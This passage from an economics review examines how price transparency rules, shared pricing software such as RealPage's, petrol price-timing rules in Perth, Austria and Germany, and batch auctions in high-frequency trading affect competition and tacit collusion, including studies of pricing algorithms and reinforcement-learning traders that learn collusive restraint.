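In December 1996 the Council formally ended publication. It acknowledged that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that found American rail freight rates rose after Congress required railroads to disclose the terms of individual contracts.

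### Anonymous offers in Alberta's electricity market

Alberta's electricity system operator published far more detail than the Danish Council, and within minutes, but it removed the sellers' names. Power companies offer blocks of electricity for each hour at prices of up to $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The operator accepts the cheapest blocks first until it meets demand, and the last block accepted sets the price for everyone. Five companies owned about 75% of the province's non-wind generating capacity in 2010. Alberta let each company offer power well above cost to recover its investment, but regulators worried about companies raising prices together.

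Ten minutes after each hour ended, the operator released the Historical Trading Report, which listed every offer for that hour. It added the companies' names 60 days later. A company could change its offers for an hour until two hours before that hour began. If it saw the offers for 5 to 6 a.m. at 6:10, it could first respond in the hour starting at 9. Any reaction to the report would therefore appear at least four hours after the offers that prompted it.

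Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found that offers often revealed which firm had made them. For example, ATCO submitted 89% of the blocks of exactly 46 megawatt-hours priced above $100. The size of ATCO's generating units could explain that, but unit size does not explain the pattern in the cents of TransCanada's prices.

On the first day of each month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents, 15 cents, 24 cents and so on up to 60, in steps of nine. Each ending rose by one cent a day for the next three days, then by ten cents a day for three more. The cycle restarted on the 8th. About 86.5% of the company's offers above $100 fitted this pattern. A large rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right between 82% and 87% of the time. Rivals could also check their guesses, because the bidders' names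 became public after 60 days.

Capital Power had a different pattern, with at least four blocks priced exactly $1 apart, such as $936, $937, $938 and $939. It appeared in about 10% of hours, usually when the company was asking higher prices. In daytime hours, Capital Power offered over 75% of its electricity below $800 when the pattern was absent, but only about 45% when it was present. ATCO's offers often looked similar, so other rivals using the pattern to identify Capital Power's offers would have been right only about a third of the time. ATCO could exclude its own offers and would have been right 80% of the time.

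To see whether companies acted on the report, Brown and colleagues checked what each company did four hours after its rivals had suddenly moved a large amount of electricity above $100. ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to make a similar move, and Capital Power 2.2 points more likely. These are sizable changes, because the two companies made such moves in only 12.1% and 6.2% of daytime hours, respectively. TransCanada showed no clear four-hour response.

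Capital Power reacted especially strongly to ATCO, which suggests that it could tell whose offers it was seeing. But the statistical evidence that companies treated some rivals differently from others was mixed, and other public data, such as each power plant's output, may have helped to identify them. The study could not establish whether the report made the market less competitive.

In a follow-up, *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Brown and Eckert (2019) tested whether the companies with unusual patterns were each maximizing their own expected profit. They found that these companies could have earned more by changing their offers on their own, and that one of them missed out on more profit on days when certain patterns appeared. This makes coordination more plausible, because a company acting alone has little reason to pass up such gains, but one taking part in tacit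 collusion may do so to keep its rivals cooperating.

In August 2013, Alberta's Market Surveillance Administrator, which monitors the market for misconduct, publicly alleged that companies were "tagging" their offers to reveal who they were and had used the report to push prices up sharply. TransCanada's pattern disappeared that month. The Administrator proposed grouping offers into price bands instead of listing them individually, but companies objected, and the dispute went to the Alberta Utilities Commission.

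In May 2017 a majority of the commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. The majority found that publication had, under some market conditions, strengthened companies' market power and led to prices that were not competitive. It also found that companies could use the report to send signals, but there was too little evidence to show that they had coordinated in any specific instance. The commission issued the order without proof of collusion, almost four years after the Administrator's first public warning.

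Companies had argued that they needed the report to forecast prices. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025) found in *Wholesale Price Prediction* that the report improved forecasts under some conditions but that the economic benefit was minimal, so ending its publication probably did little harm to the market.

### Pooled data in rent software

Power companies had to study their rivals' offers and work out a response themselves, but RealPage, a Texas company, sold landlords software that could do this for them. RealPage is the largest supplier of commercial software for pricing conventional US apartments. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, draw on confidential records from landlords' property management systems. These records include rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' acceptances and occupancy projections.

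The Department of Justice explained, when it settled its case against RealPage, that the software uses these records in two ways. First, RealPage trains its models on many landlords' data to predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew a lease. Second, when a landlord runs the software, it applies the models to a particular building and also uses competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent. A competitor's lease can therefore affect a landlord's rents even if the landlord never sees it.

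The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants the following January. It alleged that they had unlawfully shared information and agreed to use software designed to align their prices. It also alleged that special rules in the software tended to push rents above what the models would otherwise recommend, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

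ProPublica, which published an investigation of the software in 2022, reported that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting it. That figure does not show how much rents would have risen without the software. RealPage maintains that its use of data has lowered rents and reduced vacancies. The company settled before trial without admitting wrongdoing.

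The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate terms for training RealPage's software and for using it in everyday pricing. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the property owner's own confidential data and public information, such as advertised rents. For a building with less than two years of data, it may use another owner's data, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building and the data come from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys conducted before October 2024.

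Competitors' data used for training must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in effect. The department explained that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases run longer. Data at least 16 months old count as inactive without further checks. RealPage may use competitors' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer. Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on competitors' data may not distinguish areas within the country.

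RealPage also must not show one landlord another's confidential data in its pricing products, however old, aggregated or anonymous the data are, apart from the limited exceptions for new buildings and old surveys. Landlords must be free to reject its recommendations. Any limit the software sets on daily changes in a recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

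Old data with no geographic detail below the state level cannot show whether a nearby building has just cut its rent. But the software can still track advertised rents, and landlords who use the same models may choose similar prices. The settlement does keep privately negotiated discounts, the kind of information the Danish Council made public, out of competitors' pricing.

The settlement won court approval in May, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage had 180 days from the entry of an interim order to make most of the changes. That deadline fell no earlier than late May, so it is too soon to judge the effect on rents. Some of the property managers have settled too, and Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reported a final consent judgment for one of them, LivCor, in July.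 A federal judge in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in separate class actions brought by renters. A legal expert quoted in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) cautioned that this was not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

The federal settlement binds only RealPage. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that apply to other companies as well.

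California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting the price or terms it recommends. The law makes it easier to bring a case, because complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But a seller that freely follows a recommendation, without an agreement, does not clearly violate AB 325.

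New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but restricts the use of shared software more directly. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyzes data from two or more property owners or managers and recommends rents or other lease terms. The ban applies even without coercion. It covers historical data and the training of algorithms, so it appears to prohibit some uses of old data that the federal settlement allows.

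Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that regulators have focused too much on whether algorithms collude as people do. Chen says they should instead examine how pricing systems work, including what data they take in and whether competitors share a supplier. New York's law is closer to this approach than California's, which still depends largely on conspiracy or coercion.

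### Helping customers compare without helping sellers monitor

Data that help customers compare sellers can also help sellers monitor each other. In these three markets, sellers appear to have gained more from the data than customers did. The data differed between markets in age and detail, in whether they named the seller, and in who could use them.

| Source of data | Age | Detail | Identity | Audience |
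|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish price bulletins | About three months | Average and lowest prices at each plant | Named | Public |
| Alberta's trading report | Ten minutes after the hour | Every offer | Hidden for 60 days | Public, but mainly useful to power companies |
| RealPage before the settlement | Included current data | Individual leases and applications | Mostly unnecessary, since software did the analysis | RealPage's pricing software |
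| RealPage training data after the settlement | At least 12 months | No area smaller than a state | No disclosure to competitors | Models only |

A disclosure rule is hardest to justify when sellers are its main readers. Its intended audience matters most when customers can act on what they learn. Drivers who see current petrol prices can go to the cheapest station, which is the main argument for fuel price transparency. Danish builders could read what other customers had paid three months earlier, but they still had to negotiate a price. Renters never saw RealPage's pooled data.

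Removing names is a weak safeguard when sellers can put recognizable patterns into their own data. Alberta's proposed price bands would have been a stronger one because they concealed the exact cents and block sizes. Aggregation works less well when there are few sellers. If two sellers contribute equally to an average price, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own.

Delaying the release of data works better if the data is also aggregated, because sellers then can't see the current state of the market or exactly what each rival did.

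The kind of information matters too. Brown and colleagues discuss a model by Holmberg and Wolak (2016) in which power companies bid once and are uncertain about costs. In the model, companies charge smaller markups when their information is more alike, which is a reason to publish facts that affect everyone's costs. But Holmberg and Wolak warn that transparency could help companies collude when they compete repeatedly.

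Regulators have handled this trade-off differently. In 2013 the European Commission required electricity markets to disclose more, including outages and the output of individual power plants. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered requiring more disclosure in natural gas markets but dropped the idea in 2015, after the Department of Justice warned that it could help companies coordinate. An electricity regulator could publish outages and demand forecasts promptly while keeping individual offers confidential, which would help companies plan without showing them how each rival is bidding.

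## Petrol prices: rules on when stations may change them

Some governments publish petrol prices for drivers to compare and also restrict when stations may change them. Western Australia makes stations file the next day's price and hold it for 24 hours. Austria has let stations cut prices at any time but raise them only at noon. In 2013, Germany began requiring stations to report their prices in near real time, and in April 2026 it added a noon rule.

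These designs differ in what a station knows about its rivals when it sets a price, and in what happens if it raises its price and nobody follows.

| Design | When prices may rise | When prices may fall | What a station sees first | An increase that nobody follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day | Once a day | Today's prices, but not rivals' filings for tomorrow | Lasts 24 hours |
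| Germany, 2013 to March 2026 | Any time | Any time | Rivals' current prices | Can end within minutes, and the station can try again the same day |
| Austria from 2011, Germany from April 2026 | Noon | Any time | Rivals' current prices (in Austria, official reports cover only the cheaper half of stations) | Can end within minutes, but the station cannot try again until the next noon |

### How Perth's retailers learned to raise prices together

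Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, retailers submit each station's price for the next day by 2 pm. The government publishes all the prices at 2:30 pm, so no retailer can see a rival's filing before making its own. Each station must then charge its submitted price for 24 hours from 6 am the next day.

Petrol prices in Perth, the state capital, move in cycles. Stations raise them sharply, by about 11 cents a litre on average, and then undercut each other day by day until one station raises its price again. Under FuelWatch, the first station to raise its price must keep it there for a full day. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, compared pricing before and after the law and found evidence that the retailers randomized over who led an increase, as one would expect if each preferred another to go first. Wang concluded that being able to commit to a price matters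 for tacit collusion.

The price cycles puzzled economists because the leading theory assumes that sellers take turns setting prices. Wang thought this theory described Perth well even under the law, but De Roos and Katayama (2010) thought the law ruled it out because retailers now set prices simultaneously.

Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied the market over a longer period, using daily prices from every station between 2001 and the start of 2015. They found that BP, which ran about 22% of the stations, regularly bore the cost of raising prices first. If BP filed an increase on Tuesday, its rivals saw it that afternoon and could match it in Wednesday's filing, which took effect on Thursday. If they did, BP was alone at the higher price only on Wednesday.

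In April 2009, after a swing in oil prices broke the cycle, BP began raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August one rival, Caltex, switched to Fridays, and the rest did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, charging 10–15% more than its rivals for two days of every week. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a 1% difference in price shifts a station's daily sales by about 20%, so this must have been expensive. In December BP gave up and moved to Fridays as well, and the cycle became unstable without a leader.

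BP restored it in March 2010 with a single week's prices, skipping its usual Wednesday increase and raising prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The next week Caltex and two supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, began raising their prices on Thursdays, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with only some of its stations. By January 2011 it was leading with 12 to 16 stations. If BP had about 40 stations taking part, it was exposed on roughly 5% of its station-days, compared with 29% during the standoff with Caltex.

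BP also tested whether its rivals still needed it to lead. About ten weeks after the March signal, it waited until Thursday to raise prices. Caltex did the same, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so BP resumed leading. In later tests both chains raised prices on Thursday without a signal, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading. The retailers kept raising prices on the same day, although none could see what the others had filed.

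They settled on the size of their price cuts in a similar way. BP led a move to cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day between increases, and by January 2012 about two-thirds of Caltex's stations and about nine in ten stations at the other three companies did this. The six cuts totalled 12 cents by the next Thursday whatever the starting price, so a higher starting price raised margins for the whole week. BP's margin on the Wednesdays when it led rose from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

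After BP stopped leading, the retailers used the price cuts to correct their mistakes. A station that was 2 cents above the typical price on Thursday usually cut by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back to the typical price. Thursday margins still rose, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015.

Perth's average margins rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of this increase occurred across Australia. Relative to margins in other cities, Perth's rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the sample. Byrne and de Roos could not rule out secret phone calls, but retailers with a private agreement would have had little reason to spend three years testing each other through pump prices.

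FuelWatch suited this kind of signaling because it removed most of the noise. When stations can change prices at any hour, a rival may miss a brief increase or see only part of a response. In Perth, every retailer saw BP's move at 2:30 pm, and BP learned a day later exactly who had followed. Having to hold the higher price for 24 hours made leading an increase costly, but it also made the signal credible, and BP could reduce the cost by raising prices at fewer stations.

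Melbourne's retailers, who faced no daily limit on price changes, also moved to coordinated pricing. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne says that they spent almost five years disputing who would gain from the timing of price changes within the day. Perth's rule prevented that dispute, and the market there changed more quickly and smoothly. Byrne has also described a five-year transition, studied with hourly prices, in which retailers made offers and counteroffers through their prices and fought several kinds of price war. Some of the disorder that FuelWatch removed had apparently hindered coordination.

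### The dispute over FuelWatch

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission defended FuelWatch in 2007, concluding that it had lowered prices slightly. Scholars including Davidson and Harding challenged the commission in 2008. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), most academic work since then has pointed toward higher prices and tacit collusion.

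The scheme benefits drivers, who know today what every station will charge tomorrow and can rely on the price not changing while they are on the way there. Byrne and de Roos estimate that 10–15% of shoppers actively use the website each day. The rule is also unlikely to be the only cause of the Thursday pattern, because it had been in force for more than eight years before the pattern appeared. The rise in margins after March 2010 does not measure the effect of FuelWatch, which applied before and after that date.

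For its first eight years, the rule may have made coordination more fragile. Perth's price cycle collapsed three times between 2004 and 2009, after shocks that did not stop the cycles in other Australian cities, and BP had to restart it each time.

Critics point to what happened after BP found a pricing pattern that its rivals could follow. Retailers could not depart from it during the day, and they always knew what the others had just done, which helped those that wanted to cooperate. Most likely, FuelWatch did not push prices up by itself but gave a determined price leader very good conditions for raising them. A government that wanted the benefits for drivers could publish prices without making all stations set them at the same time, roughly as Germany did in 2013.

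### Live prices and pricing software in Germany

German stations must report price changes within minutes to a database run by the Federal Cartel Office, but until 2026 they could change prices at any time. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Montag and co-authors finding that this system made the market more competitive. Conjeaud's team attributes the contrast with Perth partly to simultaneous pricing, and their simulations of learning algorithms support this explanation. The comparison between the two countries is weaker evidence than the simulations because their petrol markets differ in many other respects.

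After German petrol prices became more transparent, the number of price cycles in a day grew from one to seven or eight, and stations came to change their prices more than 20 times a day. The live data also let stations' pricing software follow rivals.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied this software in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

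The results suggest that the software weakened competition between stations that both used it. If it had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors and stations whose rival still set prices by hand should also have gained from it. The results do not show whether the software had learned to punish a rival's price cuts or had simply stopped cutting prices itself.

### Why a limit on increases can work either way

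Austria lets petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. One effect on coordination is that a failed increase costs a station more than it would under free pricing. If rivals do not raise their prices at noon too, they cannot follow until the next day. The station that tried to lead must either stay more expensive until then or cut its price and wait until the next noon to try again. German stations before 2026 could try several times a day.

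The rule also makes price cuts harder to undo. A station that undercuts its rivals at 2 pm cannot raise its price again until noon the next day, even if they match the cut within minutes and it gains no customers. This discourages cuts made to attract drivers as well as cuts made to punish a rival. Perth's retailers needed years to settle on Thursdays for price increases, but the Austrian law sets a common time, so each station can expect its rivals to raise their prices at noon.

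Prices could rise even without coordination. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models a single station that does not know how busy it will be later in the day. Because the station cannot raise its price again, it has reason to start high and cut the price if demand turns out to be weak.

Suppose, for example, that a station has no costs and that its sales equal 10 minus its price in a quiet period and 16 minus its price in a busy one. Its most profitable prices are then 5 and 8. If the first period is quiet and the second is equally likely to be quiet or busy, a station that cannot raise its price later maximises its expected profit by opening at 6. It charges 1 more in the first period than it would without the rule, and 2 less in the second if that period is busy. Because the second period is busy only half the time, the expected average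 price is the same as without the rule.

If busy-period sales are instead 40 minus the price, the station's best opening price is 20. Nobody buys at that price while demand is low, but the station can charge it if demand rises, and the expected average price is well above the unregulated one. In Denter's model the average rises only in cases like this, where the station gives up all its quiet-period sales. Real petrol stations don't do that, so the model shows why they might open high but is a poor explanation for a general price increase. Denter leaves out competition and suggests that it could strengthen or weaken the effect.

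The hour at which stations may raise prices could also affect the average price. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (Siemroth, 2026) models two competing stations using German prices from February 2026. Weekday prices then peaked at 7 am, when commuters had little choice, and were lowest at 7 pm, when more drivers shopped around. If stations may raise prices only at 11 am, a station that cuts its price in the evening must keep it low the next morning, when stations earn most. In the model, stations therefore charge the same price all day, and the average price is lower than with any other hour. The model assumes that drivers do not change when they buy, although helping them do so is one purpose of such a rule.

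### What happened in Austria

Early studies of the Austrian rule were mostly discouraging. Denter cites a theoretical paper by Obradovits (2014) that models two stations whose customers have to search for prices. In that model, the rule can leave customers worse off. In a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller (2012), the rule tended to raise prices and profits.

Data from actual stations are more favourable to the rule. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austria with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of markets that resembled Austria before the reform. Denter and Siemroth both report that this study found lower prices, and Siemroth describes the short-run fall as substantial. Siemroth also cites Dewenter and co-authors (2017), who found that the rule lowered Austrian prices and that FuelWatch had weaker effects. Bernhardt and co-authors (2025) suggest that growing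 market transparency may have partly offset the initial benefit.

In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, however, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) call the Austrian results inconclusive, including those of Becker and co-authors. They also note that Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gives each station a reason to cut its price to get on the list. Any benefit may have come from combining that feature with the noon rule.

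Austria's government has since chosen a stricter limit. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament (2026) announced in March that stations would be allowed to raise prices only three times a week.

### Germany's noon rule

After the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, Germany adopted the limit of one increase a day. Since 1 April 2026, stations have been allowed to raise prices only at noon, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. *Fuel Markets in Crisis* (Jeromin, 2026) calls this the "(former) Austrian model". Germany continued to publish every station's price rather than adopt the Austrian practice of listing only the cheaper half.

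Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the rule. They defined the margin as the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, and adjusted for weekdays, holidays and existing trends. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or €3 on a 50-litre tank. The increase peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by 2 to 3 cents, but they had varied so much beforehand that the rise could easily have been chance.

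The rule applied to all German stations at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected ones to compare them with. The four weeks also included Easter and fell in the middle of an oil crisis. Petrol margins had been fairly stable before 1 April, so the sudden rise is hard to dismiss, but a two-week jump is weak evidence of where prices will settle. Later comparisons are also difficult because the governing coalition agreed on 12 April to a temporary fuel tax cut of about 17 cents a litre.

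Prices became more predictable. Instead of seven or eight peaks a day, there was one just after noon, and the cheapest hours moved to the late morning. Drivers who could choose when to fill up now knew the best time. But Denter found that average petrol prices were higher at every hour of the day in the two weeks after the reform than in the two weeks before, although crude oil had become slightly cheaper.

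Small and independent brands raised their petrol margins most. The increase at large chains was about 0.8 cents smaller, a pattern that is hard to explain simply by dominant companies leading the market, as BP had in Perth. Jung and colleagues suggest that the large chains were more worried about regulators and their reputations. The researchers did not separate stations with pricing software from those without it, so we cannot tell from their results whether the rule made coordination between algorithms easier or harder.

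By September, few people still defended the rule. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that stations were changing prices about eight times a day, down from 22. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* put the figure at six or seven, citing a first government evaluation, and said fuel had probably not become cheaper. The motoring club ADAC wanted to abolish the rule, complaining that diesel prices now varied by 17 cents within a day, more than before the reform. By contrast, Siemroth had suggested, based on a model, that a late-morning limit could flatten prices almost completely.

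The independent stations also called for abolition in August, even though their margins had risen most in April. A higher margin per litre does not guarantee higher profits. Haucap, who worked on both the Austrian experiment and the German study, said some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn as much at night.

Compliance was worse than under FuelWatch, where Byrne and de Roos describe it as nearly perfect. Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported thousands of breaches since April. Some were technical errors or increases a few minutes after noon, but the Federal Cartel Office also recorded serious violations in the first weeks. The office collects the price data, but only the 16 federal states can punish stations. One of them, Schleswig-Holstein, asked the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to consider scrapping the rule in September. The law requires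 the economics ministry to report on its effects after one year.

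## High-frequency trading: batch auctions, speed bumps and tick sizes

Trading firms on stock exchanges revise their prices within millionths of a second. The best-studied harm on these exchanges is a wasteful race for speed rather than collusion. Firms spend heavily to react to public news slightly sooner than their rivals, and investors pay for it through higher trading costs. Some economists want exchanges to change the timing of trades so that firms compete on price instead of speed. Such a rule can change what automated agents compete on, but it may do nothing about collusion even if it ends the race.

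### How a race starts

Most exchanges trade continuously, which means a computer keeps a list of standing offers and processes each new message in order of arrival. Many offers come from market makers, firms that post prices at which they will buy and sell. They earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

A market maker in London might be offering 1,000 shares at £10.02 when news arrives that a futures price has jumped in Chicago. Everyone watching can tell that the shares are now worth £10.05, so the offer is now a stale quote. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and nine other firms send orders to buy at £10.02. The fastest order reaches the exchange after 47 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the cancellation after 54. The fastest buyer makes £30 at the market maker's expense because its message arrived 7 microseconds earlier.

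The market maker cannot solve this problem by matching its rivals' equipment. If all ten firms are equally fast, chance decides whose message comes first, and the market maker loses nine times out of ten. Economists use the term "latency arbitrage" for the profit its rivals make by being first. Market makers recover their losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then clear them together at one price. If the news from Chicago arrives 30,000 microseconds into an interval of 100,000, the market maker has 70,000 microseconds left to cancel, so being 7 microseconds slower than a rival makes no difference. If the market maker fails to cancel, the nine buyers have to outbid each other,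 which pushes the clearing price toward £10.05, and the market maker receives roughly what the shares are worth.

Speed would still matter for news that arrives just before an auction closes. A firm with a 7-microsecond lead could act on news that came too late for its rivals, but only if the news arrived in the last 0.007% or so of an interval.

### One race a minute

Budish and colleagues estimated that one kind of latency arbitrage, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, was worth about $75 million a year. The total value of latency arbitrage was harder to measure because ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They had about 2.2 billion messages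 from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after the losing one, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems put it ahead. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

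The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth had lost money one second later. Still, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races totaled about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages had to be to count as a race.

They also calculated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by about 17%. Race profits equaled about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all other trading, while the average spread that investors paid was just over 3 basis points. The 17% figure is a projection from continuous trading, and actual changes in trading rules have produced less clear results.

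### Speed bumps and optional auctions

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but add a short delay, known as a speed bump. Aquilina and colleagues list several such proposals, including ones from the Investors' Exchange (IEX), the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange.

The effect of a delay depends on which messages it applies to. If the exchange in the example held every message for 1,000 microseconds, the buyer's order would take effect at 1,047 and the cancellation at 1,054, and the market maker would still lose. If the exchange delayed only the orders to buy, the cancellation would come first. That delay could be very short, because it only has to be longer than the difference in speed between the firms.

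A delay on buyers alone has two drawbacks. Market makers can also use the extra time to withdraw an offer from an ordinary investor, which makes their posted prices less dependable. And if a market maker leaves a stale quote in place, the other firms still race to reach it, whereas in a batch auction they would have to offer a better price.

Other exchanges have added batch auctions while keeping continuous trading. Cboe, a US exchange operator, won approval in 2021 to add periodic auctions to the continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Periodic auctions in Europe also run alongside continuous markets. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, warn that the effects of such auctions are hard to measure because adding one may change who trades where. For example, if investors who are cheap to serve move to the auction, trading costs there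 will look low even if the auction itself doesn't reduce them.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan provides a cleaner test because its stock exchange changed the rule for all of its shares at once, though in the opposite direction, from batch auctions to continuous trading. Until the switch on March 23, 2020, it held an auction every five seconds. According to the Taipei Times (2020), it was the only major market to run such auctions throughout the trading day.

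The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) explains that the exchange introduced new types of order, such as orders to trade immediately or not at all, at about the same time as it switched to continuous trading. The switch also came during the pandemic sell-off, which had reduced the value of Taiwanese shares by $340 billion in two weeks.

Indriawan and colleagues compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea and left out February, March and April to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and covered a full year before and after the switch. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

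| Change after Taiwan adopted continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down, saving investors NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Market makers' losses when prices move against them | Up 36.4% | Not estimated |
| Rest of the spread (market makers' other costs and profit) | Down 10.9% | Not estimated |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices, a borderline result | More than doubled across the five best price levels |
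| Trading volume | Up | Up 15 percentage points more than in Hong Kong |
| Volatility | Up | Down 18% relative to Hong Kong |

Budish and colleagues' theory predicts these larger losses for market makers. In simple averages, the losses rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points of the share price, while the rest of the spread fell from 17.73 to 15.07, so the total spread rose by about 5%. The increase was mainly in heavily traded shares, while in less traded ones the two effects canceled out.

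These estimates depend heavily on method. In an earlier version, from March 2021, Indriawan and colleagues found that trading costs rose by 21% and that the rest of the spread rose too. They had measured market makers' losses over 30 seconds instead of 15 and matched the Korean companies differently. Market makers' losses increased in both versions, so that finding is more reliable than the estimated cost to investors.

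Citadel Securities' figures also have weaknesses. Volatility in Taiwan fell by only 5.5%, and the rest of the reported 18% comes from a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong. The firm's savings estimate uses volatility as a stand-in for the spread, because an auction market has no publicly quoted spread. The two findings on shares offered are easier to reconcile, because the increase Citadel Securities found was largely at prices further from the best ones.

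Taiwan's experience supports the claim that batch auctions protect market makers from latency arbitrage. Investors appear to have benefited only a little, and may not have benefited at all in shares that trade less often.

### The cost of waiting and the problem of adoption

Citadel Securities objects that traders in a batch auction must wait to learn whether their orders have gone through, which makes it harder to manage risk or correct price differences between markets. Taiwan's experience suggests that waiting does have a downside. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened its auction interval in four steps from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that overall market quality improved.

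However, Budish and colleagues suggest an interval of a tenth of a second, while Taiwan's was five seconds in 2020. With the shorter interval, a market maker could adjust its holdings 50 times as often and still have ample time to cancel stale quotes. Market makers' other costs fell when Taiwan gave up auctions, but the data can't separate the effect of giving up auctions from the effect of ending the five-second wait.

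An exchange that wants to limit crashes may need a longer interval between auctions than one that only wants to end races. The finance professor Ravi Jagannathan found that lengthening the interval to one minute made stock price crashes considerably less severe.

Exchanges have little commercial reason to adopt batch auctions, because their revenue depends on trading volume and races generate a lot of that volume. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why continuous trading remains dominant. The few firms that win most races also have reason to defend continuous trading. A fall in volume would matter much less to investors if the lost trades came mainly from races.

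An exchange that switched to batch auctions on its own could also lose business to rivals that still trade continuously, and firms could keep racing on those exchanges. A regulator could avoid this by imposing the rule on every exchange at once, though exchanges would still lose the revenue from races. Jagannathan recommends careful market experiments to find out why batch auctions have not caught on and what academic research might be missing.

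### AI traders that collude by holding back

Traders can collude without racing or posting prices. When several of them know that a share is underpriced, each wants to buy before the others push the price up, but they can all earn more if they all buy less.

For example, two traders know that a share priced at £10 is worth £13. Each share they buy raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 100 shares, the price rises to £12, and each makes £100. If each buys only 75, the price rises to £11.50 and each makes £112.50. But like the Tilburg sellers, each trader is tempted to undercut this arrangement, because if it expects the other to buy 75, it can buy about 112 and make almost £127.

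Dou and co-authors (2025) showed that AI traders can learn this kind of restraint. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the traders used reinforcement learning, so they learned by trial and error which actions were profitable. Without any communication or agreement, they learned to react too weakly to what they knew, and earned profits above the competitive level. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price.

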